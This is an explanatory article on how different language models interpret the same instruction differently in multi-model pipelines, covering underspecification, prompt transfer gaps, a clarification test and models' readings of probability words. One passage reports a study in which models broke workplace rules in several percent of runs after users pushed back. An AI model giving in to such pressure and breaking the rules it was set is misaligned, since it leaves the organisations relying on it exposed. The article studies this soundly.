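# How different language models read the same instruction differently in multi-model pipelines

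## What does it mean for two language models to read the same instruction differently?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. Software builders often connect several of them into a multi-model pipeline, in which one model's text output becomes another's instruction or input. The model that writes or forwards the instruction is the sender, and the model that must act on it is the receiver. Models from different companies have learned from different text, up to different dates, and have been trained differently to follow instructions. An interpretation mismatch occurs when the sender and receiver take the same wording to mean different things.

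Suppose a planning model working on a shop's payment software sends the line "update the client to the current version and keep the summary brief" to a coding model from another company. A programmer on the team would know what to do, but the coding model has only the words and some files, and it must fill in the rest from its training.

"The client" could mean the library that the shop's program uses to contact the payment service, or the app that customers install. "Current version" could mean the newest release today, the newest in the coding model's training data, or the newest that works with the rest of the project. "Update" could mean changing a single version number in a settings file, or changing every line of code that the new release would break. "The summary" could be the note attached to the code change or a report to the user, and "brief" could mean one sentence or ten bullet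 points. If the planning model did the job itself, it might look up today's release and write one sentence. The coding model might install a release from two years ago and write ten bullet points, which would also fit the wording.

This looseness is called underspecification. The instruction omits requirements that matter, so several inconsistent behaviours all satisfy it. Whatever a model does on the open point is its default behaviour. Defaults often meet the missing requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of each prompt (the text given to a model, including a developer's standing instructions) and checked whether three models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did much better on formatting (70.7%) than on requirements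 that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). A sender that leaves requirements out therefore relies on the receiver's defaults, which are more likely to meet some kinds of requirement than others.

### Why builders mix models, and where readings come from

Systems that combine different models are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks, and found that 59% of deployed agents coordinate more than one model. The respondents probably lean towards the researchers' professional networks, and the figure may include systems that merely route different jobs to different models. In interviews with 20 teams, some said they send simple subtasks to a small, cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Others combine models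 with different skills, such as a chemistry model and a general one. Some keep an old model running alongside its replacement because their prompts and tests fit the old model's behavior so closely that switching can break the workflow.

Each stage of a model's training can change how it reads the example. The training data determines which sense of "client" is most familiar. The training cutoff, the date after which the data contains little or nothing, limits which versions appear in that data. Fine-tuning, the training that follows the first large-scale stage, shapes how a model follows instructions, and the human raters whose preferences guide it may favor short answers at one company and thorough ones at another. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same differences to explain why a prompt can work on one model and fail on another. It adds some mechanical differences,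 such as how a model splits text into units and which tags mark who is speaking. Llama 3, for instance, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack. The paper proposes these causes but does not isolate the effect of each. Its measure, the transfer gap, compares a model's score using its own best prompt with its score using another model's best prompt, so it combines misreading with everything else that can lower a score.

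*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, a guessing game for pairs of models. One player, Alice, sees whether a hidden animal is a cat or a dog. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that her partner, Bob, sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 points if Bob guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can also quit for a small reward. The rules attach no meaning to the light, so it is sensible for strangers to remove the wall and finish with 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, but chose "on" for cat as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" for dog to be the "natural convention".

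The models read the same signal in opposite ways, and each reading looked obvious when considering only one model. This is an extreme case, since a light in an invented game has no established meaning. "Current" and "brief" have established meanings, so models should disagree less about them.

### Mismatch, relay drift and "semantic drift"

In an interpretation mismatch, the instruction arrives unchanged. A pipeline can also lose meaning through relay drift, in which successive models rewrite the instruction. For example, a coordinating model between the planner and the coder might shorten the line to "upgrade the client and summarise the change". This drops "current" and "brief", and even an exact copy of the planning model could not recover them from the shortened version. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (2026) describes this kind of loss in a chain of three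 agents, where a neutral report becomes a critique before it reaches the agent that decides.

Differences in how models read an instruction and how they rewrite it can reinforce each other, because a model has to read an instruction before it can rewrite it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists, among other risks, a front-end agent that concentrates on splitting a request into subtasks and overlooks an ambiguity in it. The agents downstream then receive only one reading, with no sign that another was possible.

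Writers on AI often call some of this "semantic drift", which can be confusing because the phrase has several meanings. Linguists use it for historical change in a word's meaning, such as English "meat", which once meant food in general. Huang and colleagues use it for relay drift, which occurs in handoffs where each agent sees only its predecessor's output. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) uses it for meaning that becomes unstable over a long exchange between agents. A mismatch can occur with a single message, without any passage of time or exchange between agents.

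### A formal account

Let x be an instruction and its context, and y a behaviour. A model M with fixed settings defines a probability distribution over behaviours, P_M(y | x). If the coding model installs an old release in 70 of 100 runs, the probability of that behaviour is roughly 0.7.

The behaviours have to be defined as kinds of outcome, so that two notes with the same content count as the same behaviour even if their wording differs. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* by grouping answers that imply each other into one cluster and measuring how the answers are spread across clusters.

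To compare models A and B, take a distance between their distributions. A convenient one is the total variation distance:

d(P_A, P_B) = ½ Σ |P_A(y | x) − P_B(y | x)|

The sum runs over all behaviours y. The result is 0 when the models behave identically and 1 when they never do the same thing. Two batches of runs from a single model also differ slightly by chance, and the distance between those batches is the noise floor. A and B show a mismatch on x when the distance between them is clearly larger than the noise floor and none of the confounds described below explains it.

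This definition compares the models with each other, not with what the user wants. The planner and coder could agree with each other and both have the wrong client in mind. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the receiver's reading with the sender's intention. The sender expresses an intended task in a message, and the receiver reconstructs a task from the message and then acts on it. An interpretation failure occurs when the reconstructed task differs from the intended one, and an execution failure occurs when the action falls short. The intended task matters most to an engineer, but the distance between the models is a more direct measure of whether they differ.

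A distance of zero doesn't guarantee a smooth handoff either. A model that splits evenly between two readings is at distance zero from its own copy, yet two of its runs will clash half the time. Using one model throughout therefore doesn't fix an instruction that leaves too much open. Hayler and colleagues told models that they were playing the cat-and-dog game with an identical copy, which should have helped if each model had a stable idea of the natural signal. GPT-5.2 did worse. As Alice, it had removed the wall in about 75% of runs, but now it did so in about 5%. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

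### What else can look like a mismatch

Random sampling is the simplest confound. Models usually pick each next piece of text partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the number of distinct outputs was still 24% of the number of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, it was almost 99% for both. These figures overstate the problem, because the measure counts any change of wording as a new output, and even a perfectly consistent model would score 3 to 5%. Still, one run from each model isn't enough to compare them. Hayler and colleagues ran each model 100 times from the same position in the game, which is closer to what the definition requires.

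Chance alone is unlikely to explain large differences between models, though. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the underlying probabilities vary from run to run by similar amounts across models, and concludes that gaps in benchmark scores more likely reflect differences in the models' distributions themselves or in response length.

A single model's sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. If the coding model installs today's release when the instruction uses "latest" and an old one when it uses "current", a test on one phrasing reveals little about how it differs from the planner. Hayler and colleagues changed how several models played a game by renaming its signals as red and blue lights, or by translating it into German, while keeping the payoffs the same. The remedy is to run both models on several paraphrases and check whether they differ from each other more than each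 varies across the paraphrases.

Part of this sensitivity again comes from underspecified prompts. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. On a multiple-choice test, the accuracy of the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the minimal prompts and 0.6 across the explicit ones. But when LLaMA-3.2-3B judged the sentiment of film reviews, the explicit prompts gave a wider spread (11.9 points against 5.1) and a lower average.

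A coding model can interpret "current version" exactly as the planner would and still break the program because it lacks the ability to do the task. Yang, Deen and colleagues compared models' understanding of a task with their performance on it, using short factual questions sent to five models. In one run, they asked each model to pick the task the message called for, and in a separate run they asked it to carry out the task. In 56.4% of message-model pairs, the model identified the task but got the answer wrong. In another 1.4%, it misidentified the task but passed anyway, and these cases made up about a third of all misreadings. Counting downstream failures is therefore a poor way to count misreadings.

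### The clarification test

One way to distinguish a difference in interpretation from most other kinds of difference is to spell out the intended meaning in the instruction and run both models again. If the difference disappears, the models had interpreted the original instruction differently.

The idea has a forerunner in work on single models. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarifications C of an ambiguous input, appends each in turn, and splits the uncertainty of the pooled answers Y into two parts:

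H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + average over C of H(Y | x with C added)

H is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term on the right measures how much the answer depends on which clarification the model received, and the method attributes it to ambiguity in the input. The second measures the spread that remains after clarification, which the method attributes to the model. With two models, the equivalent step is to compare the distance between their answers before and after clarification.

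Here is the test applied to the running example, with invented numbers. Each model carries out the instruction 100 times, and "version 6.2" is today's release.

| Instruction (invented data) | Model | Installs an old release | Installs 6.2 | Breaks the program or does something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the current version" | Planner | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| "the current version" | Coder | 70 | 20 | 10 |
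| "version 6.2, today's newest release" | Planner | 1 | 95 | 4 |
| "version 6.2, today's newest release" | Coder | 3 | 86 | 11 |

For the vague line, the distance is ½ (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.05) = 0.65. Suppose a second batch from the coder gives 66, 25 and 9, a distance of 0.05 from its first batch, and that swapping "current" for "latest" moves it by 0.08. Sampling and wording then explain little of the gap. When the instruction spells out the version, the distance falls to ½ (0.02 + 0.09 + 0.07) = 0.09, so nearly all of the original difference came from interpretation. The remainder is close to the 0.05 between the coder's two batches and comes mostly from broken programs. If the coder had instead installed 6.2 in only 35 of the clarified runs, installed the old version in 5 and broken the program in 60, the distance would still be 0.60, which would suggest a difference in ability.

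The test can mislead. The clarification should state only what the sender wants. If it also lists the lines of code to change, it does part of the coder's work, and will shrink a gap in ability along with the gap in reading. Missing knowledge can affect both interpretation and ability. A coder whose training stopped before version 6.2 may misjudge what "current" refers to, and may still write code in the old style after being told the version number. Taparia and colleagues similarly warn that their own categories overlap and do not add up to a single total. A model can also misread the clarification, so a gap that remains is weaker evidence of a difference in ability than a gap that disappears is of a difference in interpretation.

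Yang, Deen and colleagues ran a similar test on real models. On identical messages, the share of misidentified tasks ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron-3 Nano. Most of Nemotron's excess came from a tendency to choose the last option in the list, an artifact of the questionnaire. When the right option was listed first or second, the worst model still misread 3.8 times as often as the best. The researchers then had another model rewrite the messages. Almost all of the rewrites that used the researchers' risk estimates kept the question and added a line stating the expected output, such as a request for a designer's name. Misreading fell from 4.16% to 2.31% on average. It fell by 4.96 points for Nemotron, 2.62 for Mistral Small and less than 0.7 for each of the other three. The models' rates therefore moved closer together, as expected if the models had been interpreting the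 messages differently. Some of Nemotron's improvement may have come from clearer messages reducing its tendency to choose the last option. The messages were also one-line questions, which are very different from requests to change a company's software.

Evidence from actual planners and coders is more reassuring. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) treats the step from plan to code as a basic weakness of multi-agent systems, because the code's logic can differ from the plan's. If using different models made this problem much worse, mixed pairs should do badly. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), models wrote plans for one another on two sets of programming problems, and 27 of 44 mixed pairs did at least as well as the same coder working from its own plans. The losses seem to come from differences in planning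 ability. On one of the two sets, LiveCodeBench, all eight losses involved coders that were the best planners in their group, so any swap gave them a worse plan. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, solved 50.7% of those problems with its own plans and 72.2% with plans by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company.

But every coder in that experiment also received the original problem, which spelled out the required behaviour, and could use it to correct a loosely worded plan. The coding model in the running example has only one line from the planner and no problem description to check it against.

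## Does a prompt written for one model work on another?

Replacing the model behind an existing prompt is a simpler case than a planner handing work to a coder, because the prompt stays fixed and usually comes from a person or an optimising program. Most of the evidence comes from testing models one at a time. Only the PromptBridge experiments also changed a single model inside a working pipeline.

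### The transfer gap

Wang and colleagues, who developed PromptBridge, express the transfer gap as a formula. The source model is the one for which someone tuned the prompt, and the target model is the one that now receives it. Let p_s and p_t be the prompts that give the source and the target their highest scores on a task, and let A(p) be the target's score on that task with prompt p. The gap is

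Δ = A(p_s) − A(p_t)

Both terms measure the target's performance, so the target being weaker than the source doesn't by itself produce a gap. A negative value means the target does worse with the source's prompt than with its own.

The main example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems marked by running the code. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, solved 68.70% of the problems with the best prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.47% with its own. GPT-5 solved 96.95% with Llama's best prompt and 99.39% with its own.

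Llama's gap of 10.77 points is about 18 problems, while GPT-5's gap of 2.44 points is four. If GPT-5 lost exactly four problems by switching prompts and gained none, and each change were a coin flip, all four would go the same way one time in eight. GPT-5's gap is therefore weak evidence that the prompt mattered, but Llama's is too large to dismiss as chance in this way.

However, Llama also scores 68.70% with the default prompt, the plain one the search for better prompts started from. GPT-5's best prompt therefore didn't lower Llama's score, but only lacked the improvement that came from tuning on Llama. It may even be identical to the default prompt, because the search changes a prompt only when the model fails practice problems, and GPT-5 solves almost all of them.

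The estimates can also be too high or too low. The search apparently used 50 of HumanEval's own questions, nearly a third of the test, which inflates the score of a model's own prompt and therefore the gap. The search can also miss better prompts, which makes the gap look too small. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 47.88% with the prompt tuned for it and 58.79% with a prompt that PromptBridge had adapted from GPT-4o's, so the tuned prompt was clearly not the best one for o4-mini.

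### How PromptBridge adapts a prompt

PromptBridge tries to close the gap without retraining a model or practising on the new task. It first searches for a good prompt for each model on each of 54 programming tasks. The search runs the current prompt on some practice questions, scores the answers and shows the results to GPT-5, which proposes a rewrite. It scores the rewrite the same way and keeps the best prompt so far. It also maintains three separate populations of prompts and occasionally moves the best ones between them, to avoid settling too early on one approach.

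Performance makes up 80% of the score. The other 20% is for what Wang and colleagues call behaviour, which covers whether the code parses, defines the required function and avoids risky or untidy constructions.

This produces 54 pairs of prompts, each with one version for the source and one for the target. GPT-5 summarises how the two versions differ, then uses this summary to rewrite new prompts written for the source so that they suit the target. In the shop example, the summary might list exact version numbers and a word limit as things the coder needs.

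The largest absolute gain on long tasks came on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix by editing the project's code. Tuning a prompt for o4-mini raised that model's score from 38.6% to 42.2%. OpenAI's o3 solved 32.0% of the issues with the default prompt, 33.4% with o4-mini's tuned prompt and 46.0% after PromptBridge adapted the tuned prompt, or 63 more issues than with the unadapted prompt. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 27.39%, but their own formula gives 37.7%. The lower figure comes from dividing by the new score instead of the old one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the relative gain of 15.79% was a rise from 7.6% to 8.8%, or six issues.

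Terminal-Bench is smaller, with 80 tasks that an agent carries out at a command line. Tuning the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%, or from 12 tasks to 15. Adapting that tuned prompt to o3 and o4-mini, instead of reusing it unchanged, raised their scores by 39.44% and 10.53% in relative terms. With the unchanged prompt, o3 did no better than with the default, where it solved 36.25% of tasks, so its gain from adaptation was at most about 14 percentage points. The gain for o4-mini would match a rise from 19 tasks to 21, or from 38 to 42.

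Gains on five sets of programming problems varied more by model. The average score rose from 23.5% to 29.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 37.6% to 40.6% for Qwen3-32B, but only from 44.1% to 45.0% for Gemma3-27B. The baseline was again the default prompt, so these gains combine the effect of a better prompt overall with the effect of one that suits the target model.

One of the comparison methods helps separate the two. It asks GPT-5 to improve the prompt and gives it only the target model's name, with no examples of how the models differ. This raised Llama-3.1-70B from 68.70% to 78.66% on HumanEval, two problems short of PromptBridge's 79.88%, so almost all of PromptBridge's gain there required no comparison of the two models. But on CodeContests, the same method cut o3's score from 48.61% to 31.88%, while PromptBridge raised it to 56.36%.

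In another test, closer to a pipeline where one model writes instructions for another, Wang and colleagues varied which model wrote the summary and which rewrote the prompt. They then averaged Llama-3.1-70B's scores on HumanEval and xCodeEval, another set of competition problems. Llama scored 45.0% with the unchanged prompt, 47.8% when it did both jobs itself, and 52.2% when GPT-5 did both. When Qwen3-32B did both, the score fell to 36.9%. Skill at writing prompts seems to have mattered more than using the same model to write and follow them.

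### Changing one model in a pipeline

Wang and colleagues also tested MapCoder, a pipeline in which four agents recall similar problems, plan a solution, write the code and debug it. With GPT-4o in every role, it solved 92.68% of HumanEval. They then replaced GPT-4o in either all four roles or just one, with and without adapting the prompts.

| Agents replaced | Llama-3.1-70B, original prompts | Llama-3.1-70B, adapted prompts | o3, original prompts | o3, adapted prompts |
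|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 87.59% | 87.80% | 94.51% | 95.73% |
| Coding only | 90.24% | 89.63% | 94.51% | 93.90% |
| Planning only | 92.07% | 87.20% | 95.73% | 95.12% |
| Debugging only | 88.41% | 89.02% | 93.29% | 95.12% |

With the original prompts, a GPT-4o coder solved one fewer of the 164 problems when Llama did the planning instead of GPT-4o. None of the six mixed pipelines did worse than both of the single-model pipelines built from its models, as some should have if mixing models caused frequent misreadings. Each one with a Llama agent scored between all-Llama and all-GPT-4o, and each one with an o3 agent beat all-GPT-4o.

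Adapting the prompts helped in only two of the six single-agent swaps, both involving the debugger. With the Llama planner, it led to eight fewer problems solved. These differences are small, and MapCoder's coding agent, like the coders in the earlier planning experiment, also receives the original problem.

Results were more mixed in a travel-planning pipeline, where one agent gathered information about flights, hotels and restaurants and another wrote the itinerary. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o3 as the planner but kept the prompts tuned for GPT-4o, the number of itineraries that met every constraint fell from six to two out of 180. Adapting the prompt for o3 raised it to five. But with the prompt tuned for GPT-4o, o3 satisfied 29% of the travellers' explicit demands, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, so whether the swap helped depends on the score used.

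### How often reuse does harm

The transfer gap compares a borrowed prompt with a tuned one, but many builders have never tuned a prompt and only want to know whether a borrowed one will do worse than a plain one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Each model decided whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers tuned a prompt for each model, gave it to the other ten, and compared each recipient's accuracy on 400 questions with its accuracy under a plain baseline prompt.

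The average change was −1.4 points, or about six questions. Models given a prompt tuned for another model gave the same answer as under the baseline prompt 90.4% of the time. The main exception was Qwen-0.5B, by far the smallest model, which kept only 54% of its answers when given the prompt tuned for Llama 4 Maverick.

Moving a prompt from model A to model B had a different effect from moving one from B to A, so a single measure of how similar two models are can't predict how well prompts will transfer between them. Some of this difference may be noise. When a new prompt changes about 38 of 400 answers, chance alone could shift accuracy by about 1.5 points.

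Reuse is riskier when someone has cut a prompt down to what one model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) starts with a 1,749-character worked example of turning requests for Python functions into logical formulas. A program repeatedly deleted parts of the example and kept a deletion only if the model's formulas stayed the same. Across six open models, it removed 65% of the text on average. The researchers then gave each trimmed prompt to the other five models.

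At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. At temperature 0.5, 28 did, with an average of 75.1%. Only one of the twelve trimmed prompts, from Qwen-2.5-32B at temperature 0, failed on every other model. It was about 63 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The same model's trimmed prompt at temperature 0.5 was about 97 tokens long and worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 93.4%.

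The shortest prompt, 29 tokens from Llama-3.3-70B, averaged only about 49% on other models, though length alone did not explain how well prompts transferred. Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that heavy trimming removes text that the source model can make up for with its default behavior but other models still need. A planner could cause the same problem by shortening an instruction until it is just sufficient for the planner itself. The study covers only two pairs of programming requests, so it can't establish which models write portable prompts in general.

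Compressed notes may have a similar weakness. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, cite an experiment by Goyal and Ray in which an agent's notes were passed to a new model. With compressed notes in ordinary language, accuracy rose or fell by 9 to 13 points, depending on which model passed its notes to the other, while notes with fixed fields transferred reliably.

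Their own experiment used longer text that nobody had tuned for a particular model. GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all received the same description of a rule-abiding office assistant, along with invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each model then answered 96 multiple-choice dilemmas from regulated workplaces, five times each, and responded to pushback on its first choice.

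After the pushback, Gemma complied with the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. The differences are small, but GLM still broke the rules about twice as often as Gemma. The evidence for the 2.5-point gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is weak, because the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.1 and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The description and memories also helped the models unequally, raising Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points and making no clear difference to the other two. Without them, Gemma would have been the least compliant of the three. A builder who tested on only one model would probably keep the text if that model was Gemma and delete it if it was GLM.

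### Is the gap a difference in meaning?

Wang and colleagues describe their results as a "systematic semantic shift" in how models interpret the same instruction. As evidence, they converted prompts into vectors that represent their content and compared the edits needed to turn one model's best prompt into another's. Across five coding tasks, the edits pointed in broadly similar directions. A consistent difference in how the models interpret instructions would produce this pattern, but so would adding the same formatting rules to each prompt.

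Prompts can also suit one model better than another for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues on the order of worked examples in a prompt, which doesn't change the task. Lu and colleagues ranked the orders by how well they worked for a model with 2.7 billion parameters and for one with 175 billion, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.05.

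Vera Zúñiga went further and removed the task altogether. Zúñiga gave a small model two random tokens, took the most likely next token, and repeated the process with only the latest two tokens visible. Some sequences ended in one token repeating forever. Putting the same nine tokens from a table of contents at the front made almost every sequence end this way in two models and almost none in four others. The setting is very artificial, and in four of the six models the repeating endings disappeared when the model could see 16 tokens instead of two. The result shows that the same text can affect models differently even when there is no instruction to misread, but not how much this contributes to gaps on real tasks.

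Format is a more practical alternative. Many tests mark an answer wrong if a program can't find it in the output, even if a person would see that it is correct. Let F be the share of outputs in a usable form and C the share of those that are correct. The score is then

A = F × C

A model can understand the task perfectly and still score low because F is low. With the trimmed prompts, average accuracy was 57% at temperature 0 and 70% at temperature 0.5 if combinations without usable output count as zero. All of that improvement came from F, which rose from 22 in 30 to 28 in 30, while C fell slightly. Alfageeh and colleagues also accepted a correct formula in plain prose when the prompt had asked for symbols, which makes sense if the aim is to test understanding.

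The same split explains much of the gap in another travel-planning experiment, where o3 received all the necessary information and only had to write the itinerary. With the prompt tuned for GPT-4o, o3 delivered a finished plan about 53% of the time, and 3.3% of all trips met every constraint. With the adapted prompt, it always delivered a plan, and 7.2% met every constraint. Among finished plans, the success rates were 6.3% and 7.2%, so most of the difference came from plans that o3 never delivered. This estimate is rough because there were only 6 and 13 successes.

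PromptBridge also encourages attention to format, because its search rewards code that parses and defines the right function. The prompt it wrote for o3 on coding problems consists largely of rules such as keeping the exact function names, returning only code, printing nothing and using only Python's standard library. An improvement from these rules doesn't show that o3 had misunderstood the original problem.

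Format and interpretation overlap when the prompt leaves the format open. If the shop's planner prompts the coder for "the fix" and the coder returns code with three paragraphs of explanation, the models may have different defaults about what a fix includes. If the planner's prompt specifies "code only" and the coder explains anyway, the coder more likely failed to follow the instruction. The adapted o3 prompt also contains some clarification, such as instructions for choosing between several valid answers, which the original problem may not have settled.

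Compliance results are similarly ambiguous. Before the workplace dilemmas, Kang and colleagues asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and every model strongly committed to following policy in every run. GLM's extra violations may therefore come more from giving in to pushback than from misunderstanding the rules, though a general commitment doesn't show that a model read each specific rule correctly.

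Chlenski and colleagues found the best sign that interpretation plays some part. When they replaced their plain prompt with more structured ones, the models' relative confidence in the possible answers became more alike. On average, one model's confidence explained 48% of the variation in another's, up from 39%. Fuller instructions should have this effect if they settle points that models had resolved differently, as in the clarification test.

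The changes on individual questions were much less consistent. On average, the shift in one model's confidence under a new prompt explained only 9% of the variation in another model's shift. This could happen if each model had misread different questions and the new prompt corrected those misreadings, but random variation or sensitivity to wording could produce the same pattern. The clarification test could distinguish between these explanations if it accepted correct answers in any format.

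## Do models agree on what vague words mean?

A model's score on a whole task depends on its formatting and ability as well as on how it reads the instruction. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by asking the model what a single word means and accepting only a number. Probability words such as "likely" and "unlikely" suit this method because they have a natural scale from 0 to 100 and psychologists have asked people the same question for decades.

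Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models on eleven of these expressions. Eleven of the models came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, two from Google, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, so the averages are weighted towards OpenAI's models. The researchers asked each model ten times per expression for the probability, as a whole number, that an event described that way will happen. The prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 and specified that a higher number always means more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. The human benchmark came from a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which pooled 20 studies of how people interpret such words.

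### Agreement on order, disagreement on "possible"

The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and their average ratings were close to the human averages for most of the scale. They agreed almost perfectly with each other and with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", which is unsurprising because the prompt had defined 0 as something that definitely won't happen, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as something that definitely will.

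"Possible" was the main exception. The models' average was about 51, compared with about 37 for people, and the models disagreed with each other more on this word than on any other. People disagreed about it too in the older studies, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which people used the word for, or understood it to mean, chances anywhere from 17% to 89%. One plausible reason is that "possible" can mean either that something can't be ruled out or that it has a fair chance of happening.

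Apart from the three fixed points, the models generally gave higher numbers than people. There is only weak evidence that this bias is larger for negative words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", than for positive ones, although the study's abstract emphasises the negative words. The models inflated negative words by an average of 2.1 points more than positive ones (median 0.9), and the difference was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call the result suggestive.

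They also checked whether opposites mirror each other. If μ(w) is the average number for a word and μ(w̄) is the average for its opposite, the gap is

D = μ(w) + μ(w̄) − 100

For "unlikely" and "likely", the gap was −4.3 for the models and −15 for people, so "likely to succeed" and "unlikely to fail" would differ by about 4 points for an average model and 15 for an average person. Switching between the two phrasings is therefore less risky when the receiver is a model, although the gap varied considerably between models.

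A second prompt asked for the number along with a reason of three or four sentences. Most models then answered more consistently from run to run, but the models did not move closer to each other, and some moved further apart. Smaller open models such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B moved further from the human values for "possible" and "probable". The study gives no single figure for how much the spread widened, and the cause is uncertain. The requested format put the number before the reason, so a model that followed that order chose its number before explaining it.

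Some models became less consistent when they had to explain their answers. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 then varied sharply on "possible", perhaps because they interpreted the word differently in different runs, though they gave nearly identical answers across runs for almost every other word. In other cases, models failed to follow the task. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes rated "impossible" at 50 or even 90, and GPT-OSS-20B rated "almost certain" at 1 in a run where it had estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

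### Is the word ambiguous, or do the models differ?

A builder could use past surveys of people to find the risky words if models disagree about "possible" because the word is vague in English. If the disagreement instead comes from each model's own quirks, the builder would have to test the specific models that send and receive the instruction. Research on labelling and scoring texts gives some support to both explanations.

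*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with people who had sorted the same texts into categories. The models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had also divided the people, which suggests that the texts or the category definitions were ambiguous. But *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the differences between models to the models themselves. In that study, models from seven providers scored companies' calls with investors on thirteen measures, and disagreement among the models did not predict later disagreement among analysts or unusual trading. That test is fairly indirect, because analysts and traders react to much more than the wording of a call.

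Older work also suggests that training data affects how models interpret vague words. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested 17 probability expressions and found that GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. ERNIE-4, which was trained mainly on Chinese text, assigned different probabilities than GPT-3.5 to several expressions, even when both received the same Chinese prompts. These models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

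The 2026 probability study tested every word on its own, outside any sentence. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. A receiver might therefore interpret "the update is unlikely to cause problems" differently depending on its prior assumptions about the update. The 2026 study also used only one template for each condition, and another phrasing might have produced a different bias. It ran each model at its provider's default temperature, which could account for some of the variation.

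### From a number to a word and back

In a pipeline, the sender turns an estimate into a word and the receiver turns the word back into an estimate. Petridis and colleagues tested both steps, but with the same model doing each. They drew a number x between 0 and 100 and asked the model for a word or short phrase that described it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own word and asked for a number, x̂. Each model did this five times for each of 30 draws, or N = 150 trials, and its round-trip error was

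E = (1/N) Σ |x − x̂|

A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would have an average error of 25, so a useful model should do much better. A model that uses only a few different numbers can't avoid some error. With k numbers, it does best by dividing the scale into k equal bands and answering with the middle of each. The average distance from the middle of a band is a quarter of the band's width, so the minimum average error is 25/k.

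| Model | Different numbers used | Lowest achievable error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.67 | 8.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 |

GPT-5.5 recovered the original number to within about 4.5 points on average. Llama3-8B did worse than a model that always answers 50, and its limited range of numbers explains only about 2 points of its error. Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral-7B also failed to beat the 25-point average error from always answering 50. When the researchers randomly shuffled Mistral-7B's answers among the questions, about one shuffle in ten scored at least as well as the real pairing.

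Smaller models usually did worse than larger ones from the same family, though each family had only a few members. This matters because the receiver is often a small, cheap model, and it could cause errors that a better sender wouldn't fix. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, chose words about as consistently as a typical model in the test, and Petridis and colleagues trace its failure to the second step, where it turned words into numbers.

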